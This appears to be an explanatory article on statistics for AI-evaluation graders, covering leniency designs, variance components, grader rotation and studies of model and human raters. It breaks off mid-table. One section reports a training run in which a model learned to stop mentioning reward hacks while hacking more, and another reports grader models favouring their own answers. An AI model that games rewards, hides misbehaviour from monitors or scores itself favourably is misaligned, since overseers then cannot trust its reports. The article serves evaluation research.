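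When each team grades 10,000 transcripts, its flag rate has very little noise. The calculation is less reliable when the company has 100 individual graders who each grade 200 transcripts. The standard method, two-stage least squares, first predicts each verdict from the flag rate of the grader who gave it, then relates later misbehaviour to the predicted verdict.

A grader's observed flag rate includes the verdict on the transcript being analysed. When a grader happens to receive a bad agent and flags it, the grader looks a little stricter, and the agent is also more likely to misbehave later. Over thousands of transcripts, this pulls the estimate towards the misleading comparison of flagged and unflagged copies. Economists call this many-instrument bias, because each grader counts as an instrument.

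Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule for its size, which holds approximately when graders explain little of the variation in verdicts:

bias of two-stage least squares = bias of the ordinary comparison / expected F.

The F statistic measures how much graders' observed flag rates vary compared with what chance alone would produce. Its expected value is about 1 if all graders are equally strict. Otherwise it is roughly

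expected F = 1 + n × V / S,

where n is the number of transcripts per grader, V is the variance of the graders' true flag rates, and S is the variance of single verdicts around each grader's rate. If half of the graders flag 30% and half flag 20%, V is 0.0025 and S is 0.185. With 200 transcripts each, the expected F is 3.7.

In the invented case, the ordinary comparison gives +5 and the true effect is −5, a bias of 10 points. Two-stage least squares would leave 10 / 3.7 = 2.7 points of that bias, so its estimates would average −2.3. If the same 20,000 transcripts went to 1,000 graders with 20 each, the expected F would be 1.27 and the estimates would average about +3, the wrong sign. This bias is a problem for a company that hires hundreds of freelance graders, though a company with three model graders and thousands of transcripts per grader can largely ignore it.

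To fix this, the evaluator calculates each grader's flag rate without the transcript in question. For a grader with 20 transcripts, the evaluator uses the other 19. The result is called a leave-one-out or jackknife estimate.

Assignment pools complicate the remedy because subtracting the pool average from the leave-one-out rates brings the omitted verdict back in with a minus sign. If the 100 graders worked in 20 pools of five, a formula from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues implies that this shortcut would give estimates averaging about −6. They recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which first adjusts the grader indicators for the pools and then leaves out each transcript when estimating its grader's strictness. If whole shifts go to one grader, the analyst must leave out the whole shift.

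Many economists treat an F below 10 as a warning. By the rule above, two-stage least squares has a tenth of the bias of ordinary least squares when F is 10. UJIVE can work with a much lower F if there are enough graders. Chyn and colleagues advise against using an F cut-off to discard studies, since selecting on F can make the distortions worse.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested the methods on 32,514 startup patent applications from a study by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist. The patent office approved 65% of them. The estimates below are the percentage points by which approval raised the chance of each later outcome, with standard errors in brackets.

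| Later outcome | UJIVE | Two-stage least squares | Ordinary comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filed another application | 17.3 (5.5) | 23.2 (1.6) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| Had another application approved | 25.9 (5.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 22.3 (0.5) |
| Had a later patent cited | 18.3 (4.9) | 17.3 (1.4) | 16.4 (0.5) |

In every row, two-stage least squares falls between UJIVE and the ordinary comparison, as expected from the theory. Its standard errors are less than a third as large as UJIVE's, but they overstate its precision, because the noise that biases the estimate also shrinks them. The gaps between the estimates are less conclusive, since the largest, 5.9 points for filing another application, is about one UJIVE standard error. The main finding, that a first patent leads to more patents, holds under every method.

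### Testing the assumptions

Some violations of the design's assumptions can be detected in the data. Frandsen and colleagues' test relies on the implication that average outcomes should be nearly equal for graders with nearly equal flag rates. Suppose one grader flags 20% of transcripts and another flags 22%. If monotonicity holds, their verdicts would differ on only 2% of transcripts. If exclusion and random assignment also hold, rates of later misbehaviour can differ by at most 2 percentage points, apart from sampling noise. If the gap is 3 points and noise can't explain it, at least one assumption is false. The test checks whether average outcomes follow a smooth curve as flag rates rise, and whether the curve is ever steeper than the range of possible outcomes allows.

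Coulibaly and colleagues use more of the information in the data. Suppose 3% of a lenient grader's transcripts are both flagged and followed by misbehaviour. A stricter grader should flag those same transcripts, with the same consequences, plus some others, so the stricter grader's figure can't be below 3%. Likewise, the share of transcripts that are passed and followed by misbehaviour can't rise as graders get stricter. The researchers prove that inequalities of this kind detect every violation of the assumptions that the data can reveal. Their test rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession in court data from a study by Stevenson.

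Such a rejection doesn't show which assumption is false. The judges may have ranked defendants differently, which violates monotonicity, or affected them in some way other than through the decision under study, which violates exclusion. Coulibaly and colleagues take random assignment for granted and consider these two assumptions more open to doubt.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose a test of average monotonicity that resembles the calculation for deletions. If flagged deletions made up 6% of the lenient team's transcripts and 4% of the strict team's, deletions would account for −2 of the 10 extra points. Their share among the compliers would be −20%, which is impossible if monotonicity holds. The patent data showed no impossible values, but the researchers warn that their test will probably detect only gross violations.

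If stricter graders also write more useful critiques, and the benefit grows in step with their flag rates, later misbehaviour will fall smoothly as flag rates rise, just as it would if only the flags mattered. Frandsen and colleagues' test wouldn't detect the critiques' effect. For patents, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest checking directly for other ways an examiner could affect a startup. An examiner who approves more applications might also decide faster, and a quick decision could help a startup by itself. An analyst can check this by using review time as the outcome and testing whether the instrument predicts it. An AI evaluator could do the same with critique length, though a long critique isn't necessarily a useful one.

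### Extrapolating to transcripts nobody reviewed

Leniency differences also help when verdicts are missing. In many evaluations, experts check only the transcripts that an initial grader flagged. They can tell how many flags were correct, but they never see the misbehaviour that the grader passed.

Court records have a similar gap, because courts learn whether a defendant commits an offence while awaiting trial only if a judge releases the defendant. In their research on bail, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used differences between judges to extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone, for whom no outcomes would be missing. The equivalent for transcripts is a grader who flags everything, so that experts review every transcript.

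Suppose three graders receive comparable transcripts, and experts review all the flags:

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Confirmed misbehaviour, as a share of all transcripts | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Confirmed misbehaviour, as a share of flags | 50% | 35% | 27% |

The experts confirmed misbehaviour in 8% of grader C's transcripts, so the true rate is at least 8%. Without further assumptions, it could be as high as 78%, because nobody has checked the 70% that C passed.

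The pattern of the flags suggests that the true rate is much lower. Moving from A to B adds 10 points of flags and 2 points of confirmed misbehaviour. Moving from B to C adds another 10 points of flags but only 1 point of misbehaviour. If the graders flag the most suspicious transcripts first, at most 10% of the transcripts C passed should contain misbehaviour. Those would add at most 7 points, so the true rate would lie between 8% and 15%.

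To get a single number, the evaluator has to fit a curve through the three points and extend it to a flag rate of 100%. The choice of curve matters a great deal:

| Curve | Fitted values at 10%, 20% and 30% flagged | Estimated misbehaviour at 100% flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 5.2%, 6.7%, 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Power curve | 5.0%, 6.8%, 8.1% | 13.7% |
| Logarithmic curve | 5.0%, 6.9%, 8.0% | 11.4% |
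| Gains halve with every 10 points | 5.0%, 7.0%, 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Quadratic | 5.0%, 7.0%, 8.0% | −13.0% |

The quadratic curve passes through all three points but gives an impossible answer. The straight line misses the slowdown and ends above 15%. The other three curves fit the data almost equally well but still differ by nearly 5 percentage points. A larger sample would make the three points more precise but wouldn't show what happens between 30% and 100%. If one of the graders flagged 90%, the curves could differ far less.

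The extrapolation also assumes that the graders are equally good at spotting misbehaviour. Grader C may have caught little with the additional flags because little misbehaviour remained, or because C is bad at spotting it. In the second case, more than 10% of the transcripts that C passed could contain misbehaviour. The experts must also apply one standard to everyone's flags, which is easier if they can't see who made each flag or why.

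AI evaluators usually have a better option than extrapolation, because they can ask experts to read some of the transcripts that the grader passed. If the true rate is 11.4%, about 4.8% of the transcripts that C passed contain misbehaviour. A random sample of 1,000 of them would give the overall rate to within about 1 percentage point, without extrapolation. Courts can't do the same, because releasing a random sample of dangerous defendants would put people at risk. Extrapolation makes more sense for old evaluations where the company has deleted the unflagged transcripts, or for misbehaviour so rare that a random sample of practical size might contain none.

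### Randomising the consequence

A company that decides what follows a flag can randomise that step, which raises the same question about the instrument itself. In the invented case, an engineer could rewrite the instructions for a random half of the flagged copies. The share of copies with rewritten instructions would then differ between the halves by 100 percentage points, compared with 10 in the leniency comparison. If later misbehaviour were about as common, an experiment with about 200 copies would be as precise as the leniency comparison with 20,000.

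Direct randomisation also removes the need for monotonicity. It makes exclusion easier to satisfy, because the engineers can give both halves the same critique and vary only the rewrite. To study the same kind of transcripts as the leniency design, the company could limit the experiment to cases where a strict and a lenient grader disagree, which are also the cases where leaving an agent unchanged is easiest to defend.

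A researcher should therefore randomise the consequence whenever that is feasible and safe. It may not be safe if the agent has access to payments or medical records, and a company can hardly ban customers' accounts at random. In such cases, researchers can use the existing differences between graders instead. These differences are also useful to outside researchers, who may obtain past verdicts and outcomes but can't change how the company responds to flags.

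### When the verdict is the training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader's verdicts therefore change the model. A lenient grader can make the model misbehave more, and if the grader has a blind spot, the model can learn to exploit it. If the same grader's flag rate is low after training, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the grader doesn't notice.

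Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often but didn't take fewer. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google looked for reward hacking, meaning solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

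Suppose those features track the true number of hacks, and the model began with 100. It would have mentioned 89 of them. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned 80, so the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. A grader who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10%, even though hacking had risen by 26%. Counting hacking-related words would have suggested an even larger improvement.

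Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them, but two training runs can differ by chance, and Google analysed an existing run instead of designing an experiment to test this.

Randomly assigning transcripts to graders within one training run wouldn't measure how each grader's verdicts change the model, because every verdict feeds into the same model. A researcher would need to train several copies from the same starting point, randomly assign a grader to each copy, and have a grader that wasn't used in training score them all. The sample size is then the number of copies, no matter how many transcripts each one produces. With two copies under a strict grader and two under a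 lenient one, the strict pair would take the top two places one time in six even if the graders had no effect. With five copies under each, the strict five would take the top five places by chance only one time in 252.

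## Every grader scores every transcript

Someone evaluating an AI model can have every grader score every transcript, because grading a transcript doesn't change it. Statisticians call this a crossed design. A court can't hold the same bail hearing before five judges, because the first decision releases or detains the defendant.

The evaluator can then count how often two graders disagree, and have the same graders rescore the transcripts to see how much of the disagreement comes from each grader scoring the same transcript inconsistently.

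Suppose a large pool of graders flags 20% of transcripts on average. Two verdicts on the same transcript differ 7.44% of the time when they come from the same grader, and 18% of the time when they come from different graders. The squared difference between two verdicts is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, and its average is twice the variance of whatever differs between the two readings. Repeat noise therefore has a variance of 0.0744 / 2 = 0.0372, and everything that differs between two graders' readings, including repeat noise, has a variance of 0.18 / 2 = 0.09. If the graders' flag rates have a variance of 0.0028, as in the earlier example with ten graders, subtracting that and the repeat noise from 0.09 leaves 0.05 for pattern disagreement. A verdict with a 20% chance of being a flag has a total variance of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so the remaining 0.07 comes from the transcripts, some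 of which look worse to everyone than others.

### What each source adds to a published rate

These four numbers are called variance components. Let T be the component for transcripts, G for grader leniency, P for pattern disagreement (the grader-by-transcript component) and E for repeat noise. If J graders each read the same I transcripts K times, the overall flag rate R has the variance

Var(R) = T/I + G/J + P/(I × J) + E/(I × J × K).

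With 500 transcripts, one grader and one reading, this is

0.07/500 + 0.0028 + 0.05/500 + 0.0372/500 = 0.0031,

and the square root gives a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Leniency contributes 90% of that variance. It is the smallest of the four components, but the other three shrink as transcripts accumulate and G/J doesn't.

| Design | Verdicts needed | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
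| 500 transcripts, one grader | 500 | 5.6 points |
| 500 transcripts, one grader, five readings each | 2,500 | 5.5 points |
| 5,000 transcripts, one grader | 5,000 | 5.3 points |
| 500 transcripts divided among five graders | 500 | 3.0 points |
| 500 transcripts, all read by five graders | 2,500 | 2.7 points |

Using ten times as many transcripts or repeating the readings barely helps. Most of the improvement comes from using five graders instead of one. Dividing the transcripts among five graders takes no more grading than using one, and it gets nearly the same precision as the full crossed design. The crossed design is still necessary at some point, because an evaluator can't estimate P and E separately when each transcript has only one grader. An evaluator might have every grader score a few hundred transcripts to measure the components, then divide the rest among them.

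This way of planning a study comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains it for language models that score learners' writing. A "G-study" estimates the components, and a "D-study" uses them to predict the precision of other designs, as the table does. Kishore's example uses simulated scores for 120 written requests. Each grader's repeated scores agree very well, with a typical reliability of 0.93 out of 1. When differences between models and between prompt wordings count as error, the reliability of a single score falls to 0.74. Five readings by the same model with the same wording raise it only to 0.78, while four readings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

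The evaluator also has to decide which graders the result should represent. The standard error of 2.7 points in the table treats the five graders as a sample from a larger pool, so it includes uncertainty due to which graders were picked. If the evaluator only wants the rate this panel would give, the panel's average leniency is part of the definition of that rate, and the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Statisticians call the graders random in the first case and fixed in the second. Both choices are legitimate, but a developer who quotes 1.3 points can't claim that another reasonable panel would give a similar rate.

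Five graders are also too few to estimate precisely how much strictness varies across the pool. If strictness follows a bell curve, an estimated spread of 5.3 points between five graders has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points, even with unlimited transcripts.

Leniency matters much less if the purpose is to find the worst transcripts for a senior reviewer, because a uniformly strict grader ranks them in the same order as a lenient one. Pattern disagreement and repeat noise change the order. With one grader, differences between transcripts account for 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.05 + 0.0372) = 45% of the score variance that affects the ranking. Having that grader score each transcript five times raises the share to 55%, while having five graders score each transcript once raises it to 80%.

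### One grader for both models

Leniency also drops out when evaluators compare two AI models and the same grader scores both. Write grader j's flag rate for model k as

F(j,k) = M(k) − L(j) + g(j,k),

where M is the average rate over all graders, L is the grader's leniency, and g is any extra strictness this grader shows towards this model. Subtracting one model's rate from the other's gives

F(j,1) − F(j,2) = M(1) − M(2) + g(j,1) − g(j,2).

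Suppose graders flag an average of 20% of one model's transcripts and 16% of another's. A grader who is 5 points stricter than average with both models flags 25% and 21%, so the gap is still 4 points. If the grader is only 2 points stricter with the second model, the rates are 25% and 18%, and the gap is 7 points. This difference in strictness is called a grader-by-model interaction, and using one grader for both models doesn't remove it.

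More transcripts don't remove it either. With 500 transcripts from each model and the components above, a single grader's comparison has a standard error of 2.5 points if there is no interaction and 3.8 points if g has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 5,000 transcripts from each model, the standard errors are 0.8 and 2.9 points.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured such interactions in a crossed design. Five models each gave ten answers to every two-turn question in MT-Bench, an 80-question test of general conversation. The same models then graded every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for the models that the panel ranked first and last overall.

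| Grader | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.39 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 6.09 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 5.99 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 7.16 | 2.72 |

If the graders differed only in leniency, they would all give the same gap between any two models' scores. Qwen tied for first place under its own grading, which Zhu and colleagues read as consistent with self-preference. But Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Their evidence on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is stronger. In MindEval, a test in which models conduct simulated therapy sessions, Claude scored its own sessions 1.45 points above GPT-5.2's on a five-point scale. For the other four graders, the difference ranged from −0.18 to 0.77.

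The two tests also show that a grader's leniency can depend on the task. Gemini 3 Flash scored every model above the panel's average on MT-Bench, but scored the two weakest models well below it on MindEval. Both tests mainly measure answer quality, so these effects may differ in size for safety flags. An evaluator should at least measure leniency on the kind of transcript the grader will read.

### Rotating the graders

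Having all five graders read everything takes five times as many grader calls as using one. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared several ways of using five grader calls per question. In one, the model answers once and all five graders score that answer. In another, the model answers five times and a randomly chosen grader scores each answer. In their preferred method, CyclicJudge, the model answers five times and the graders take turns. Each grader then scores equally often, so the graders' constant differences from the panel average cancel, and averaging over five separate answers reduces the effect of the model's randomness.

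They resampled their data 5,000 times for each method and checked how often the method ranked a different model first than the full panel did on all the data.

| Method | Different winner, 5 calls per question | Different winner, 50 calls per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One grader for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| Random grader for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five graders for each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
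| Graders take turns | 20% | 0.2% |

Increasing the budget tenfold did not help the single grader, as the formula predicts. On MindEval, where the models were further apart relative to the noise, a single grader still picked a different winner from the panel about 20% of the time, but all three methods with several graders always picked the same winner as the panel.

Rotation also works with one verdict per transcript. An evaluator can shuffle 500 transcripts and deal them out to five graders in turn, 100 each. Transcripts often arrive sorted by task, so without shuffling, a regular rotation could give one grader all the transcripts of a certain kind. With the variance components from the invented example, though, rotation would hardly improve on assigning each transcript to a random member of the panel. The standard error around the panel's average is 1.8 points either way, because leniency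 accounts for so little of a single verdict's variance. In the MT-Bench data, leniency was a much larger component, and rotation cut the variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment.

The panel average can still be wrong. If every grader scores a certain style too highly, rotation doesn't remove that bias. And if each grader overrates its own answers, the average score of each of the five models on the panel rises by one-fifth of the amount it overrates itself, while a model from outside the panel gets no such increase.

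### Strictness on a scale of odds

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't be the whole story for flag rates. A grader who is 5 points more lenient than average can't flag 5 points fewer of a model's transcripts when the average grader flags only 1%. Many-facet Rasch models, which examiners have long used to compare human raters, avoid this by working with odds. For a flag, the simplest version is

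log[P / (1 − P)] = θ(i) + s(j).

P is the probability that grader j flags transcript i, θ is how strongly the transcript looks like misbehaviour, and s is how strict the grader is. The "facets" are the things that can shift a verdict, and an analyst can add more, such as a term for each criterion in the rules. If graders give marks from 1 to 5 instead of flags, the model also includes a threshold for each step up the scale.

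Strictness has its largest effect on borderline transcripts. If the average grader flags a transcript 50% of the time, a grader whose s is one unit above average would flag it 73% of the time. The same difference in strictness raises a 5% chance of flagging to 12.5% and a 95% chance to 98%. Suppose the average grader has a 50% chance of flagging each transcript from one AI model and a 5% chance of flagging each transcript from another. The average grader finds a gap of 45 percentage points between the models and the stricter grader finds 61, although the stricter grader doesn't favour either model. Some grader-by-model interactions measured in percentage points are therefore due only to strictness, and analysts should check whether they persist on the odds scale.

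The model has no term for pattern disagreement. It assumes that a stricter grader is more likely to flag each transcript, an assumption similar to monotonicity in the leniency designs. Any departure from this assumption ends up in the residuals, the differences between the actual verdicts and the predicted ones.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined those residuals for 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models had marked each summary on four criteria. After adjustment for strictness, the people's and the models' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. The sizes of their residuals, which show where the raters in each group departed most from the predictions, correlated at only 0.15. The models had much more trouble than the people checking whether a summary agreed with its source, while the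 people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent. When the researchers compared only the three expert raters with the larger models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for residuals stayed at 0.09. Adjusting a model grader's strictness to match a human's may therefore fix its average score but leave it unreliable on different cases from the human.

The UK AI Security Institute's framework in *Skewed Score* puts these effects into one regression. Dubois and colleagues model a hidden score as

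φ = β0 + β1(grader) + β2(model) + β3(grader, model),

and cut-offs turn φ into the mark that the grader gives. β1 measures strictness, β2 the difference between the AI models, and β3 the grader-by-model interaction. The analyst can add terms for individual questions or for the length of an answer. The regression is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect. It can also pull estimates for individual graders towards the average for their type, human or AI, which works like the shrinkage described earlier.

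An example from Dubois and colleagues shows why an agreement statistic isn't enough. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In the example, alpha is below zero, but removing each grader's average strictness with the fitted regression raises it substantially. Most of the disagreement therefore came from strictness, and little from which answers the graders preferred. These scores are simulated, though, and real graders might disagree mostly about individual answers.

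### Twelve graders and 977 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies these methods to real scores in an audit of essay grading. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on the 0–1,000 scale of the national secondary-school exam.

Compared with the human marks, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points higher on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. The human marks may be a poor standard because they came from websites that don't identify who marked each essay, but the spread between the models doesn't depend on them. Trained people differ much less. On a second set of essays in English, two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the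 scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the range across 11 models with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

The usual way to validate a grader, correlating its scores with human marks, would have missed this, because a correlation doesn't change when a grader takes 100 points off every essay. All 12 models' scores correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56.

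Subtracting each model's average error removed only some of its disagreement with the human marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays were failed by Amazon's Nova Lite but would have passed on the human marks. After a correction based on 100 human-marked essays, that fell to 10%, but Nova Lite now passed another 16% that the human marks would have failed. Together, these make up 26% of the essays and reflect disagreement about individual essays, which no adjustment for leniency can remove.

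Sunkavalli attributes 16.7% of the variance to differences in the models' strictness, whereas Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% to differences between graders. The figures look contradictory, but they are shares of different things. The 16.7% is a share of the variance of single scores. The 94% is a share of the variance of a benchmark mean, where averaging over many questions has already removed most of the other noise. The essay components can be converted from one to the other with the same kind of formula as before, for the average of all 977 essays scored once by one model:

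| Source | Share of the variance of single scores | Share of the variance of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essays | 56.7% | 0.3% |
| Essay topics | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Grader strictness | 16.7% | 96.3% |
| Grader by topic | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Grader by essay | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Repeat noise | 7.8% | less than 0.1% |

In the other direction, graders account for between 18% and 29% of the variance of single scores on MT-Bench, depending on which model's answers they scored, so the two studies agree fairly well. The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of average. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a study of doctors who graded AI answers to health questions, found that the criterion being applied explains about 16% of the variance in whether an answer passed, but only about 4% of the variance in whether the doctors disagreed.

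Such shares also depend on what the graders were given to read. Sunkavalli chose essays from across the range of human marks, and warns that a different sample would change the 16.7%. In Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of the checks wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 both for its verdicts and for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, changing the spread of quality among the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

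This is a problem for fixed cut-offs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a grader. But a good grader could fall below 0.7 on a set of very similar answers. Evaluators would do better to publish the components themselves and describe how they chose the transcripts.

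### New versions and repeated readings

A model grader's scoring can also change when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in every pair by more than chance could explain.

| Change of grader | Shift in average essay score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
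| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts go in both directions, so an evaluator can't assume that newer graders are stricter. If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next, its pupils would have appeared to get 133 points worse. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. The provider stopped serving Sonnet 4 partway through the audit, before that model had scored the English essays.

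Agreement with the human marks changed along with leniency in four of the five pairs, whereas Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change only in leniency. Someone monitoring only agreement would therefore often have noticed that something had happened, but not whether scores had gone up or down.

The remedy is to have both versions grade the same set of old cases. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but the 19-point shift needed about 100. Detecting a shift in safety flags would take many more transcripts, because a flag contains much less information than a mark out of 1,000. If two versions of a grader disagree on 10% of transcripts and the newer one flags 2 percentage points more, an evaluator would need to regrade about 2,000 transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

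Repeat noise is a serious problem for individual verdicts but a smaller one for averages. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better. Each model repeated the comparison 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own most common verdict on that question. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the questions and reached 56% for one. It could exceed 50% because the models could also declare a tie.

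Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for typical pairs. The order of the two answers also varied at random, and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever came first, so some of the apparent noise may be a consistent effect of order. On average, it took 11 votes for their majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 votes.

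Taking more votes from a grader makes its scores more consistent but doesn't necessarily make it agree with other graders. Yagubyan's two models agreed on only 76% of the questions. In the essay audit, random word choice accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation in each model's repeated scores. Turning that randomness off made the scores more consistent but changed each model's average by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

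Taking the majority verdict from repeated readings can change the flag rate. Suppose a grader has a 5% chance of flagging each of 1,000 harmless-looking transcripts. One reading of each would produce about 50 flags, but a majority of 11 readings would almost certainly produce none. Averaging the 11 verdicts would reduce noise without changing the rate.

### People who rate safety

Crossed designs are rare with human graders, because few people will read hundreds of transcripts and few projects can afford to pay them to do it. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) includes an early exception in AI safety, in which 123 people in the United States all rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The researchers later removed 19 people for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same rating,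 which left 104 ratings per conversation.

In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies that it will be there when the person returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Because every rater also scored the other 349 conversations, the crossed design can show whether one group was stricter in general or reacted to this subject in particular, which ratings of a single conversation can't show.

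Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with those of 990 other conversations and fitted multilevel models, which account for each person rating many conversations and many people rating each one. They found that race, gender and age affected ratings in combination, so a single average for women or for Asian raters would hide differences within those groups. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters, for example. Unusually frequent disagreement with the others was one reason the researchers reviewed raters for possible removal, so the remaining ratings may understate how much people disagree. The researchers also counted a conversation as unsafe if a rater objected on any of up to 24 questions, so a rater could easily look strict.

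Ignoring who gave each rating can make weak evidence look strong. *Who and What?* (2026) repeats an analysis by Pei and Jurgens of how people's backgrounds affect the way they label text. Every statistically significant effect disappeared once the analysis gave each person their own baseline. The variance formula shows why. In the invented example, five graders each read 500 transcripts. Treating the 2,500 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the flag rate, but the correct figure is 2.7.

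In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in the DICES ratings. They simulated two AI models, one that rated conversations as the human raters did and one with 30% of its responses changed at random, and tested whether the data could tell them apart. With 5,000 human ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation. It rose to 0.045 when the same raters rated every conversation, as they had in reality. In a larger set of social media comments, where the same people labelled batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more ratings per item than the usual three to five.

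An evaluator can correct scores for strict raters as well as allow for them in the error bars. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a method for checking veterinary advice, fits a Rasch-type model to people's ratings of how much harm a claim could do. The raters agreed only moderately (alpha 0.47), but their order from most to least strict was almost perfectly reproducible (reliability 0.99, compared with 0.76 for the order of the claims). A simple average of the ratings would therefore have depended on which people rated each claim.

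### Answers that can be checked

Graders disagree much less when each question has a known answer. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Grok 4.3 graded the responses using the verified answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 2,750 of them, agreeing with Grok on 97.6%. The models got slightly more than half the problems right, so two graders who marked responses correct at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

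Akimitsu used newer and stronger models as graders, which may explain part of the contrast with Yagubyan's 76%. The difference in tasks should also matter, because a grader with an answer key has to decide whether two answers match, while someone rating a conversation about lynching has to decide what counts as unsafe.

Even 97.6% agreement could be too low for measuring a rare behaviour. If all the disagreements in the exam had gone the same way, the two graders' totals would have differed by 2.4 percentage points. That is small compared with the exam's main result, a 12.3-point fall in accuracy when a problem included an irrelevant passage, but it is nearly 40 times the 0.063% rate of severe misbehaviour that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

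## Strict graders and inaccurate graders

A crossed design shows how much graders disagree, but not which graders are right. If every grader on a panel overlooks the same kind of misbehaviour, they will all agree. Flag rates don't show which graders are right either, because they depend on both a grader's threshold (how suspicious a transcript must look before the grader flags it) and the grader's accuracy.

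Accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of misbehaviour that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable behaviour that the grader passes. A grader with 90% specificity wrongly flags 10% of acceptable transcripts.

Suppose 10% of transcripts contain misbehaviour. Each grader judges how suspicious a transcript looks and flags it if the level of suspicion is high enough. Levels of suspicion follow one bell curve for acceptable transcripts and another, with a higher average, for transcripts that contain misbehaviour. The two averages are two standard deviations apart for a skilled grader but only one apart for a less skilled grader, whose curves therefore overlap more.

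| Grader | Acceptable transcripts flagged | Misbehaviour flagged | Flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled, lenient | 2.3% | 50% | 7.0% |
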